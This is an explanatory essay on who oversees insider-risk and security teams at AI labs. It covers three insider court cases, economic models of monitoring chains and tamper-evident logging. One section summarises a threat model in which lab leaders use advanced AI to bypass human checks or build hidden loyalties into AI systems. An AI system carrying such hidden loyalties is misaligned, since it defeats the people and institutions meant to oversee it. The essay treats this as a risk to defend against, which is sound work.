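# Who audits the auditors at an AI lab, and where oversight of overseers can stop

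## What security teams at an AI lab can do, and why watching them starts a regress

AI labs employ insider-risk teams to look for theft, sabotage or misuse by staff, usually by reviewing logs and device activity. Members of these teams see much more of what their colleagues do than most executives do. Someone has to check the team members too, and someone else has to check that person. This is an old problem in politics and law, and AI labs now face it as well.

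An analyst on such a team can see which files each colleague opened, which programs they ran, and what they copied and when. If the software alerts her that a researcher, who is a friend of hers, copied forty gigabytes from a restricted store to a laptop at 1 a.m., she can read everything behind the alert, mark it "expected work activity" and close it. The team closes several hundred other alerts that week, nearly all of them correctly, so nobody else at the company has a reason to look at this one, even if the friend was stealing.

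The analyst needed no technical skill for this. She used the access the company gave her, in the way her job required, and reached a wrong conclusion on purpose.

### The teams and their access

Job titles vary between companies, but the work falls into three kinds. The insider-risk team relies on monitoring software that reports file copies, uploads, the use of external drives and sign-ins at odd hours. Rules or statistical models score this activity and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. An analyst reviews the activity around the alert, then closes the alert or opens a case, which may go to lawyers, HR or the police.

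Security operations deals with intruders from inside and outside the company. Its engineers gather logs from across the company into one searchable store. A log is a machine's record of events, such as who signed in and from where, which files they opened and which commands they ran. The engineers also write the detection rules, and when something goes wrong they can cut a laptop off the network, copy its disk or block an account. In many companies they also run the store, so they decide which machines send logs to it and how long it keeps them.

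Identity administrators create accounts, add them to the groups that can open particular files or machines, and reset passwords. Their job is not to observe or review others, so they are not watchers in the strict sense, but every watcher signs in through an account that an identity administrator can change.

People in all these jobs hold privileged access, which lets them change systems, read other people's data or override controls in ways ordinary staff can't. One form is break-glass access, named after the glass pane over a fire alarm. It is an emergency account that skips normal approval so that someone can make urgent repairs when, for example, the sign-in system has failed. The company accepts the risk on the understanding that someone will review the use afterwards. The weakness in this arrangement is that the engineer who used the account may also be the one who writes the explanation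 of why it was needed.

Collusion is an agreement between a watcher and the watched, or between two watchers, to hide what one of them found. The analyst and her friend may never have discussed it, in which case one did the other a favour without any agreement. The damage is the same, and a design that guards only against explicit conspiracies will miss it.

Definitions of "insider" differ. The British government's authority on personnel security once reserved the word for people who exploit their access for unauthorised purposes, but in 2023 widened it to anyone with authorised access or knowledge. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper that applies the methods of personnel security to AI, uses the narrower sense, in which an insider is someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. It argues that insiders do more damage than outsiders because the organisation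 trusts them, they have legitimate access to valuable things, they understand its security arrangements, and they may have authority over others. A member of the security team has the first three of these advantages to an unusual degree, and a senior member has all four. Martin and Mercer also caution that much of established practice in personnel security has only a limited basis in evidence, which is a reason to be wary when a vendor or consultant describes a control as proven.

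### An inventory of the watchers' powers

A designer's first task is to list what each watcher is able to do, rather than what their job description asks of them. Most of what a watcher may be able to do falls under five powers: seeing other people's activity, altering or deleting records, suppressing alerts, accusing someone falsely, and choosing what the company records in the first place. The table compares the three roles on these powers and gives a possible misuse of each power.

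| Power | Insider-risk analyst | Security-operations engineer | Identity administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Reads a colleague's messages for private reasons | Searches the logs for signs of an inquiry into himself | Adds himself to a group and opens its files |
| Alter or delete | Rewrites the notes on a case | Deletes log entries, or shortens the time the store keeps them | Deletes an account after using it, so that acts are hard to tie to a person |
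| Suppress an alert | Closes an alert about a friend as harmless | Writes an exception so that the rule no longer fires | Moves a friend's account into a group that monitoring exempts |
| Accuse falsely | Opens a case on a rival from true but selected activity | Relabels records so that they name someone else | Resets a colleague's password and acts under that name |
| Choose what is recorded | Leaves a person off the list for closer monitoring | Leaves a server out of log collection | Creates a shared account that no log can trace to one person |

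Some entries in the table are harder to police than others. A false accusation has a victim, who will usually protest. Deletion can leave a gap, which someone may notice if they know what should be there. A wrongly closed alert leaves a complete and orderly record in which only the judgement is wrong. The last row is harder still to police because there is no record at all. A designer with limited time might reasonably start with suppression and the choice of what to record, though these are the least dramatic entries.

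Powers can also combine. An engineer who can both delete log entries and write detection rules can do something forbidden, delete the record of it, and turn off the alarm that the deletion would have triggered. In a small company, one person may hold two or all three of the jobs, and the table should give that person a single column. It should list the permissions that accounts actually have today, since people tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs.

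### When the investigator was the offender

In three American court cases, people who held such powers used them to commit or hide a crime and had some part in the inquiry into it.

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and sold secrets to Soviet and then Russian intelligence, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. For much of that time he worked in counterintelligence, where he routinely handled the files a foreign service would most want to read. In the late 1980s, as a supervisor in the unit that analysed Soviet intelligence, he oversaw a study of reports that Moscow had a source inside the Bureau. He was in effect looking for himself, and he gave the study to the KGB. Years later he searched the FBI's case database for his own name and home address to learn whether anyone had opened a file on him. The database logged those searches and the FBI listed them in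 its 2001 affidavit, but it seems to have used the log only after it already suspected him.

Meanwhile the FBI's mole-hunters had worked out that there was a spy, but they spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. They identified Hanssen only after a former Russian intelligence officer sold them material from Moscow's file on its source, including a recording of Hanssen's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it. Hanssen pleaded guilty and received a life sentence. In 2003 the Justice Department's Inspector General blamed the affair more on deep weaknesses in the FBI's internal security than on any great cunning by Hanssen.

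The second case is closer to the daily work of a technology company. Nickolas Sharp was an engineer at Ubiquiti, which makes networking equipment. Prosecutors never named the firm, as the trade publication SecurityWeek noted, but the press identified it early. According to the technology site TechSpot, Sharp used his administrator credentials for the company's cloud systems to copy hundreds of code repositories, as well as private files, from its rented servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* dates the theft to December 2020. Sharp then anonymously demanded about $2 million in bitcoin while purportedly working to repair the breach he had caused.

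His case includes examples from almost every row of the table. He changed the log retention policies, which set how long a system keeps its records. He also altered the names of session files to make his activity look like his coworkers', according to Digital Watch's *Ubiquiti employee jailed for staging ransomware attack on own company*. After the FBI searched his home in March 2021, he posed as a whistleblower and told the journalist Brian Krebs that an outside hacker had gained full control of the company's cloud accounts. SecurityWeek reports that Ubiquiti's shares fell roughly 20 per cent as a result, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value.

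Sharp hid his location with a VPN, a service that relays a user's traffic so it seems to come from elsewhere. While he was copying about 155 repositories, his internet connection briefly failed, the VPN dropped, and Ubiquiti's systems recorded his home IP address. Investigators also traced the VPN subscription to his PayPal account, according to a trade-press report that the security database Vulners reposted. He could not tamper with PayPal's records as he had with Ubiquiti's.

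Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reports that at sentencing he claimed the scheme began as an "unsanctioned security drill". The judge rejected this defence. The FBI had accepted a similar excuse from Hanssen in the early 1990s, when he broke into a colleague's computer and said he was demonstrating a weakness. Testing defences is a legitimate part of the job, so security staff can always offer this excuse. A company can remove it by requiring that someone outside the team know about every such test beforehand.

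Peter Williams was more senior than either of them. He ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops tools for breaking into phones and computers and sells them to the American government and its allies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole at least eight components of these tools between April 2022 and August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million. Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. Williams had "super user" access, which let him view all activity, logs and data on the network, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws largely on court papers. He copied the code to a portable hard drive.

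In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. The company opened an internal inquiry and had Williams supervise the investigator. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), citing his statement of offence, reports that the inquiry found nobody had compromised the secure network, except for a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Trenchant gave the FBI this finding in November.

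In February 2025 Williams told a developer over a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant later fired the developer, who learned from colleagues that the company believed he had stolen tools for attacking the Chrome browser. He denied it, saying that he worked only on iPhones and had no access to such tools. Prosecutors said that Williams stood idly by while a subordinate took the blame. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* notes that the court documents do not address whether Williams arranged for the developer to be blamed.

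The FBI had been running its own investigation since November. In July 2025 its agents asked Williams how someone might take code from the network without setting off an alarm, and he described the method he had used himself. Days earlier he had sent the broker another stolen component. He confessed in August, when the agents confronted him with receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts with the broker and evidence of his anonymous email accounts. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that the government estimated the contractor's loss at $35 million, and that neither Trenchant nor L3Harris was accused of wrongdoing.

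In each case the decisive evidence was somewhere the offender could not reach: in Moscow's files, with a payment company, or in a broker's contracts. A company's own logs also helped against Sharp, but only because his connection happened to fail. In the Hanssen and Williams cases an innocent person came under suspicion, and Sharp tried to make that happen in his. This seems a natural result of letting the culprit near the inquiry, since investigators who cannot find the offender may still feel pressure to blame someone.

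The three cases establish that the powers in the table are real, that vetted and well-paid people have abused them for years at a time, and that taking part in the inquiry did not expose any of them. Three cases cannot show how common such abuse is. They are also a skewed sample, because everyone in it was caught, and an offender with better control of the outside evidence would not appear in it. None of the three was an insider-risk analyst at an AI company.

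### Why an AI lab raises the stakes

Like Trenchant, an AI lab has compact, valuable files that a thief could sell and a buyer could use at once. The most important are a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system. A thief who copies them has the system, and the lab cannot take it back. Internal use is another worry, because a lab uses its most capable systems itself, often before anyone outside has seen them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Apollo Research, found that governance of this use was largely absent and public information about it was thin. The study recommends that companies set tiers of access according to need and create dedicated bodies to oversee internal use. Whoever administers those tiers would hold exactly the powers in the table.

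In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a lab's information security should hold even against its own senior executives. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and employees to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse, delay or talk. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead, which would remove this check. The leaders of AI projects are the people best placed to exploit this. They could claim exclusive use of the strongest systems on grounds of security, or direct the building of systems with hidden loyalties.

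This demand is unusual because corporate security normally protects the company on behalf of its management. The head of security reports to an executive, who sets the budget and can replace him. An executive without a privileged account can tell an identity administrator to grant one, or tell an engineer that a project is too sensitive for the usual logging. If the Forethought argument is right, the inventory should also include anyone who can give orders to the people already in it, and a security team that answers only to those executives cannot be the last check on them.

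The premise is open to doubt. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and they make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, and they place more hope in safeguards that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight. Even a lab board that finds this scenario remote would have to deal with a smaller version of the argument, which does not depend on speculation about future AI. Williams was the senior executive of his company, and its defences failed to stop him.

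### The regress, and the measure of an answer

Suppose the lab deals with the friendly analyst by having her manager review every alert she closes. The manager could then protect her or a friend of his own, so the head of security reviews the manager, the chief executive reviews the head of security, and the board reviews the chief executive. This creates a regress of oversight, in which each watcher seems to need another and the logic provides no stopping point.

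Besides making the chain longer, each added layer gives another person broad access to sensitive records, because reviewers have to see what they review. That person is another target for a bribe or a foreign intelligence service. People higher in the chain also have more authority but less independent information about whether to use it. The manager can read the activity behind an alert, while the board reads a quarterly summary that the security team wrote.

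The classic statement of the problem is a question from the Roman satirist Juvenal, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?" People now quote it about police forces and governments, but in his sixth satire it is about a husband and wife. Friends advise the husband to lock his wife in and post guards, and the speaker answers that she will plan ahead and begin with the guards. Juvenal's objection is more that the first guards will collude with her than that the chain of guards has no end.

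Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier, contains the opposite view. When Socrates and Glaucon agree that the guardians of their ideal city must not get drunk, Glaucon remarks that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guardian. The remark is less naive than it sounds out of context, because Plato tries to stop the regress by producing people who do not need watching. He goes on to prescribe a long, controlled education for the guardians and to forbid them private wealth.

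Modern employers try a mild form of this with background checks, security clearances and high salaries. These probably do keep some bad candidates out. But Hanssen had passed the FBI's screening, and Williams came from Australia's signals intelligence agency and earned more than $775,000 in 2024, while his thefts were under way. A lab that relies on character alone depends entirely on judging it correctly and on nobody changing afterwards. Few people who have since studied the question have been satisfied with Glaucon's answer or thought the regress hopeless. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, for example, took up Juvenal's question directly and argued that the chain of overseers can end under certain conditions.

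Ending the regress will not remove the need for trust. Martin and Mercer define trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects well of another's intentions or behaviour, and some vulnerability remains in every arrangement. It is useful to identify exactly where it lies. Residual trust means the people, machines or assumptions that must still be relied on once an arrangement is in place, and it can be used to compare arrangements that otherwise have little in common.

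The manager's review of closed alerts changes what the lab has to trust. Instead of trusting the analyst alone, it now trusts that the analyst and the manager will not collude, that the manager reads the alerts rather than clicking through them, and that his list of alerts is complete. Whether the list is complete depends on whoever administers the alerting software, a person the lab may never have thought of as a watcher. A theft that once needed one dishonest person in the security team now needs two, or the software administrator acting alone.

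## Deciding where the chain of watchers can end

Putting a manager above the analyst made the theft harder, but a lab cannot keep adding managers. Hurwicz (2007) explained why in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*: "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Asking each guardian to watch several people only delays the problem, because they eventually run out of attention.

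Hurwicz's field, mechanism design, is the study of rules under which self-interested people produce the result the designer wants. Its models usually assume that people choose only among the moves the rules allow. Hurwicz objected that people also consider illegal moves, and he called the game that includes them the "true game". The inventory of watchers' powers lists moves in a lab's true game. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules in the true game leaves a person worse off than keeping them.

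### Hurwicz's ways out

A chain of watchers can sometimes end with a device instead of a person. Hurwicz's example is a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, though he thought such devices were perhaps the least important of his answers. A lab could similarly install hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building, but it would have to trust whoever installs and adjusts the hardware.

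Hurwicz put more weight on "intervenors", guardians who follow the rules out of conviction and have enough power or standing to make lower guardians follow them too. A chain can end at such a person because she does not need watching. He thought intervenors might be rare but did exist, and gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it. In his reading, Glaucon assumed that every guardian was an intervenor. The difficulty for a designer is judging in advance who is one, as the FBI's mistake about Hanssen shows.

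A chain of watchers can end with voters without depending on anyone's conviction. Suppose police officers take bribes and their elected supervisors tolerate it. Citizens who suffer from the crime can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to discipline the officers. For this to work, the people at the end of the chain must bear the harm, notice that something is wrong and be able to remove whoever is responsible. Outsiders don't vote for a lab's head of security, and they would see no sign that an alert had been wrongly closed. A board that answers to shareholders comes closest to meeting these conditions, though it gets most of its information from management.

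Hurwicz also sketched a circle in which three guards are enough for everyone to have a watcher. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. But Hurwicz assumes that watching makes people truthful, which is most of what one would want to prove. The guards could also agree to go easy on one another, and a lab that has rival teams check each other must prevent them from doing the same.

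Hurwicz's last example is an unnamed agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting and prosecuted the members. These officials were unelected, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz used this single anecdote only to show that self-interest can sometimes produce honest enforcement. It also suggests a danger, because officials who advance by exposing corruption have a reason to allege it even where there is none.

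### The owner as the last watcher

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, the economists Alchian and Demsetz (1972) had already proposed another way to end the chain, for private firms. They consider work done in teams, such as two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the total weight how hard each man worked, so each is tempted to slack. A specialist can watch them, but then someone must make sure she does her job. Alchian and Demsetz would let her keep whatever is left after everyone else gets their agreed pay. If she watches carelessly, the team produces less and she bears the loss, so she needs no monitor.

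The Williams case shows how a stake in the business can deter theft. Williams stood to earn up to $4 million from thefts that cost the contractor an estimated $35 million, so an owner of the whole business would have lost far more than he gained. On those figures, even a 12 per cent share of the loss would have cost Williams more than the contracts could bring in.

Ownership works much less well as a check on a founder or chief executive whose own conduct is the worry, because it discourages only what reduces the owner's wealth. A founder who hides a security failure just before selling shares gets a better price for them. One who builds a hidden loyalty into an AI system, as Davidson and colleagues fear, wants something that never appears in the company's accounts, and most of the harm falls on people outside the company. A larger stake would not change that. It might make things worse,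 because the monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's theory also decides who stays on the team and could remove anyone who objects. A lab can reasonably rely on an owner to care about theft from the company, but it needs another way to end the chain of watchers when the concern is misuse by the owner.

### A chain of self-interested watchers

Hurwicz gave examples of self-interested people enforcing rules, but he did not formally analyse his circle of guards. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, proved a negative result for a chain in which each watcher has a new watcher above him. In his model, the watchers care only about their own payoffs, and any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal if both gain from it.

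The chain begins with someone who may commit a crime. The first watcher either investigates, at a cost, or does nothing. If the person is guilty, an investigation uncovers this with some probability. If the watcher then says he found nothing, the process ends. If he says he found guilt, he receives a reward, the accused pays a fine, and a second watcher is assigned to find out whether the first had proof. If the second accuses the first of inventing the charge, a third examines the second, and so on without limit.

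Rewards for watchers must be large enough to prevent bribery. Suppose an analyst has proof that a researcher stole files. He would lose $500,000 if she reported him, and the lab would pay her $50,000 for a proven case. Both gain if he pays her any sum between those two figures to bury the proof. To prevent this, the lab must pay her at least as much as he stands to lose, and somewhat more if the next watcher might falsely accuse her. When the rewards are too low, watchers sell all their true discoveries, and only false accusations become public.

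But high rewards tempt watchers to accuse people without evidence. Strulovici compares four strategies. In the table, R is the watcher's reward for an accusation, and P is the fine he pays if the next watcher accuses him. An investigation costs c and uncovers real wrongdoing with probability λ. The person he watches has done wrong with probability γ. The next watcher investigates honestly with probability β and accuses regardless of the facts with probability δ.

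| Strategy | What the watcher does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful investigation | Investigates, and accuses only if he finds proof | λγ(R − δP) − c |
| Blind accusation | Accuses without looking | R − (λβ + δ)P |
| Switching | Investigates, then accuses whatever he finds | λγ(R − δP) + (1 − λγ)(R − (λβ + δ)P) − c |
| Closing | Announces, without looking, that he found nothing | 0 |

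The next watcher accuses someone who made up a charge with probability λβ + δ. If the reward R for accusing is greater than the expected fine, (λβ + δ)P, a false accusation pays on average. Blind accusation is then better than closing, and switching is better than truthful investigation, so the watcher always accuses. To keep him honest, the fine P must be at least R/(λβ + δ). This is more than R, because even an honest investigator sometimes misses a lie, which makes λβ + δ less than one.

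The next watcher could take a bribe from the liar to stay silent, so his reward must be at least as large as the fine the liar would otherwise pay. It must therefore be larger than the first watcher's reward, the third watcher's must be larger still, and the required rewards grow without limit. Strulovici proves that if detection is imperfect and rewards have any upper limit, no watcher in a chain free of collusion ever investigates truthfully.

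### How fast the rewards must grow

Suppose an investigation detects wrongdoing with probability 0.8 and costs 1, and no reward can exceed 10. Each fine can be no larger than the next watcher's reward, so fines cannot exceed 10 either. A watcher will pay 1 to investigate only if lying would raise his expected fines by at least 1. Because fines are capped at 10, this requires the next watcher to investigate honestly at least one time in ten.

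A liar faces the greatest risk if the next watcher investigates honestly exactly one time in ten and makes blind accusations the rest of the time. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9, or 0.98. Each reward must therefore be at least 1/0.98 times the previous one, so rewards must grow by about 2 per cent a round. A starting reward of 2 would pass the limit of 10 after about 80 rounds.

This is the slowest growth the model allows, and it requires the next watcher to make things up nine times out of ten. If that watcher always investigated honestly, a liar would face a risk of only 0.8, so rewards would have to grow by 25 per cent a round and would pass the limit after eight rounds. Better detection slows the growth, but only perfect detection stops it. With detection at 0.99 and everything else as in the first calculation, a reward of 2 would take about 1,600 rounds to pass 10.

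The limit matters even though no company will ever have an eightieth watcher. Honest checking cannot continue at one level after it has stopped at the next, and a real chain stops long before the eightieth level.

Suppose a lab's board is the last watcher, and nobody checks what it reports. Investigating takes the board time, and it suffers no consequence for being wrong, so a purely self-interested board will not investigate. The head of security knows that the board's verdict on him will not depend on whether his report about the manager is true, so he has no reason to spend effort on finding out. The manager can work out that the head of security will not investigate, and the analyst can work out the same about the manager, so no watcher in the chain has a reason to investigate. Adding more watchers does not help, because the same reasoning applies to a chain of any length.

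Strulovici's earlier abstract, *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (2016), gives another reason why later watchers lose interest. Each time one level finds nothing, it becomes less likely that there is anything to find, and eventually reopening the case is no longer worthwhile.

The unravelling argument requires people to believe that everyone above them is purely selfish and to reason from this through every step, which few people at work do. The model also assumes that corrupt neighbours can rely on their deals, but no court will enforce a bribe, and either side may report it after the money is paid. The theorem is more useful for identifying what a design cannot safely depend on than for predicting how staff will behave.

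It also has a gap that matters for insider-risk teams. In the main model, a report of "nothing found" ends the matter, and the friendly analyst made this kind of report. Strulovici sketches an extension in which the next watcher checks these reports as well. The result then holds if the chance of detecting a false accusation and the chance of detecting a wrongly cleared case add up to less than one. If the two chances are equal, each must be below one half, so the 0.8 in the worked example is too high. A lab whose reviewers would recognise most wrongly closed alerts is therefore outside the theorem's proven range. This is a good reason to check closed alerts as carefully as accusations, although it does not guarantee that the lab's oversight will work.

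### Which assumption each method attacks

Strulovici's impossibility theorem depends mainly on three assumptions: watchers care only about their own payoffs, neighbours can bargain, and detection is imperfect. A designer can treat these as a list of things to change, and each practical method of oversight tries to make at least one of them false.

| Method | Assumption it attacks | Intended effect |
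|---|---|---|
| Protected records | Imperfect detection | Later reviewers can examine the same evidence as the first one |
| Rival teams | Bargains between neighbours | A culprit has to buy the silence of several teams |
| Random review and planted tests | Bargains and imperfect detection | A watcher cannot tell which cases someone will check, or which offences are staged |
| Rotation | Bargains between neighbours | Colleagues have less time to build the trust that an illegal deal needs |
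| Outside auditors | Bargains between neighbours | The reviewer's pay and career do not depend on the people under review |
| Protected public overseers | Self-interest and bargains | People with a legal duty to report can do so without fear of dismissal |
| Publication | Self-interest | The people whom abuse would harm can look for it themselves |
| AI auditors | Imperfect detection and self-interest | Software reads far more records than staff could, and has no use for a bribe |

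Each of these methods can fall short of its aim. An outside auditor who wants the lab's business next year has a reason to make a deal with the lab. Planted tests, which the economist David Rahman built into a formal contract in 2012, work only if the person who stages them does not warn the watcher.

Even with a higher detection rate, better monitoring technology may also not show what a person believed or intended. Strulovici notes that body cameras have sometimes failed to settle how much danger a police officer believed he was in. Similarly, logs can show that a researcher copied files, but not whether she meant to steal them.

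### Whether someone has to care about the truth

Self-interest is the most disputed of the three assumptions. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, argues that some ethical conduct may be necessary even when watchers do not take bribes. His main example is a doping test in which one laboratory tests an athlete's blood and a second laboratory then tests the spare sample. By then the second laboratory has the only evidence left, so it can report whatever suits it without being contradicted. The first laboratory therefore gains nothing by being accurate, because the second report will not depend on the truth.

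Even a thousand samples would not solve the problem. Honest testing would eventually use up all but one of them, and because everyone can foresee what would happen then, nobody has an incentive to test honestly even at the start. Paradoxically, the samples would go unused and never run out.

Strulovici calls the shrinking supply of evidence "information attrition". It does not affect a mathematical proof, which people can check any number of times, and he shows that suitable rewards can keep selfish investigators honest when evidence is of this kind. A log that nobody can alter is more like a proof than a blood sample, because checking it does not use it up. But repeated checking cannot correct a fault in the original evidence. Police in Germany, Austria and France found the DNA of a presumed serial killer at 40 crime scenes over fifteen years. The DNA belonged to a woman at the factory that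 made the cotton swabs the police used to collect samples.

Where evidence does run out, Strulovici's remedy is a later watcher who can be relied on to seek and report the truth, so that everyone before her has reason to fear her findings. Even a small chance that she is honest may be enough if the rewards and penalties are large. If the chance is one in ten, the rewards and penalties must be roughly ten times as large as if her honesty were certain.

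The people below the final auditor must also believe she is honest. Even a corrupt auditor may keep them honest while her good reputation lasts, but an honest one has little effect if everybody thinks she is corrupt. So a lab has a practical reason to choose a final reviewer whose independence its staff can see for themselves.

Hurwicz believed in intervenors but thought that enforcement could succeed without them. Strulovici replies that the circle of guards ignores corruption between the guards. Their views on voters are closer than this suggests, because Strulovici calls a watcher "non-ethical" only if her preferences do not depend on the fact in question. A citizen who wants the police to catch the burglars who rob her cares about the fact, though for selfish reasons. A chain can therefore end with someone who would suffer from a false report as well as with someone of unusual integrity.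 This means a lab can also look for final watchers among people whom theft or misuse would hurt, such as business partners whose secrets are on its servers.

The philosopher O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, reached a similar conclusion without a model. She sees no complete answer to who guards the guardians, because every measure against betrayal relies on trust at some point. She also warns that targets distort the work they are meant to improve, as when hospitals shorten their waiting lists by favouring procedures that reduce the numbers fastest. She gives examples from British public services but no measurements. Her warning still applies to any lab tempted to pay its insider-risk team for each accusation.

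### Making abuse costly

A lab may not need watchers who are always honest, as long as abuse leaves the abuser worse off, and even corrupt watchers can help ensure that. Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, considers an offender who bargains with the officer who catches him. Suppose the offence is worth 10 to the offender and the officer catches him half the time. With an honest officer, any fine above 20 deters him. A corrupt officer settles for a bribe of half the fine, so the fine has to be above 40, twice as high, but it can still deter him.

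Now suppose that the fine cannot exceed 30. The officer will report the offence only if the reward is more than 30, since otherwise a bribe pays better. The lab or the state then adds a second officer, who has a 50% chance of catching the first when he takes a bribe, and the fine for bribery is 40. The second officer is also corrupt, and instead of reporting the first he demands a bribe of his own. This still makes bribery less profitable for the first officer, who will now report honestly for any reward above 20. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra had earlier modelled this recursion in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, where an officer who takes a bribe must expect that someone may catch him and bargain with him for another bribe.

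This is consistent with Strulovici's theorem because the officers in Mishra's model can hide an offence but cannot invent one, so high rewards do not tempt them to make false accusations. A lab gets closer to Mishra's model if it requires evidence that a watcher cannot fabricate. Even then, some abuse will remain. When Mishra lets the officers choose how hard to work, no finite penalty eliminates crime, because officers with nothing to catch would stop looking.

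The argument that penalties deter watchers is convincing for everyday abuses such as reading a colleague's messages, where the gain is worth much less than the watcher's job. It is weaker for the theft of model weights. A foreign government could pay a thief more than any penalty could take from him, so he might not be deterred even if he were certain to be caught. To prevent such theft, a lab has to make sure that no single watcher can carry it out.

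## Keeping a record that the watchers cannot rewrite

The power to edit the record is probably the first to take away from any single watcher. A rival team, a randomly chosen reviewer and an outside auditor will all ask to see the logs. If the engineer under review can tamper with the logs first, as Nickolas Sharp did at Ubiquiti, all three will examine only what the engineer chose to leave.

A tamper-evident log lets other people find out if someone deletes entries, but it does not prevent the deletion. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can. Preventing deletion takes a medium that can be written to but not erased, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

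### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even a single comma gives an unrelated one. With a good function, nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Someone who has kept only a file's hash can therefore tell later whether the file has changed.

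A hash chain does the same for a growing log. The computer hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash, so each hash depends on everything before it. The table shows a four-entry log of the night when the friendly analyst's colleague copied the files. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Event | Hash | Hash after someone deletes entry 2 |
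|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher signs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Researcher copies 40 GB to a laptop | a94b | (gone) |
| 3 | Software raises an alert | 03df | 5b80 |
| 4 | Analyst closes the alert | e652 | 19ca |

If an engineer deletes entry 2 and leaves the rest alone, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches, and anyone who checks will notice. A more careful engineer also recalculates every later hash, as shown in the last column, so the chain is consistent again. But it now ends in 19ca instead of e652, so anyone who wrote down the original final hash can tell that the log has changed. If everyone who wrote it down works for the engineer, the chain does not protect the log from him.

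So the lab needs a co-holder, an outside party that keeps its own copy of the latest hash. The co-holder should also keep the number of entries, because a log cut off after entry 3 is still a valid chain and looks complete to anyone who doesn't know there was a fourth.

An engineer can remove a whole episode from the record before the lab sends out the next hash, and the co-holder will then receive a hash of the edited version. He has up to a day to do this if the lab sends a hash every midnight, but at most a minute if it sends one every minute.

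### Keys that the machine erases

Some machines, such as laptops, can't report that often. Schneier and Kelsey designed a method for machines that can only sometimes contact a trusted one. The two machines first agree on a secret key, A₀. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a code that authenticates the latest hash in the chain. It then hashes the key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases the old key.

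An intruder who takes over the laptop after entry 3 will find the key for the next entry, but he can't work out the earlier keys because nobody can run a hash function backwards. He can delete entry 2, but he can't produce valid codes for a rewritten history. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can derive every key and detect the change when the laptop next connects.

The method protects only the entries written before an intruder takes over the machine. Schneier and Kelsey concede that the intruder controls what it logs after that. They also say the method is unnecessary where a fast, reliable connection lets the machine send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. An AI lab's servers normally have such a connection, so immediate copying suits them better. In both arrangements, whoever runs the trusted machine can falsify the record, so the team that runs the logging machines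 should not also run the trusted one.

### Proofs from a Merkle tree

Checking one entry in a long hash chain takes a lot of data because an auditor has to work through every entry between it and the latest hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one random event belongs to a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a chain, while their prototype did it with 3 kilobytes.

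It used a form of Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For the four-entry log, let h₁ to h₄ be the hashes of the individual entries. The computer calculates h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), and then the root, R₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄). The root depends on every entry. The lab signs the root and sends it to the co-holder.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that entry 2 is there, the lab gives the auditor the entry along with h₁ and h₃₄. She hashes the entry to get h₂, combines it with h₁ and then with h₃₄, and compares the result with the root she already has. In a log of four entries, the proof needs two extra hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of 80 million entries needs about 27.

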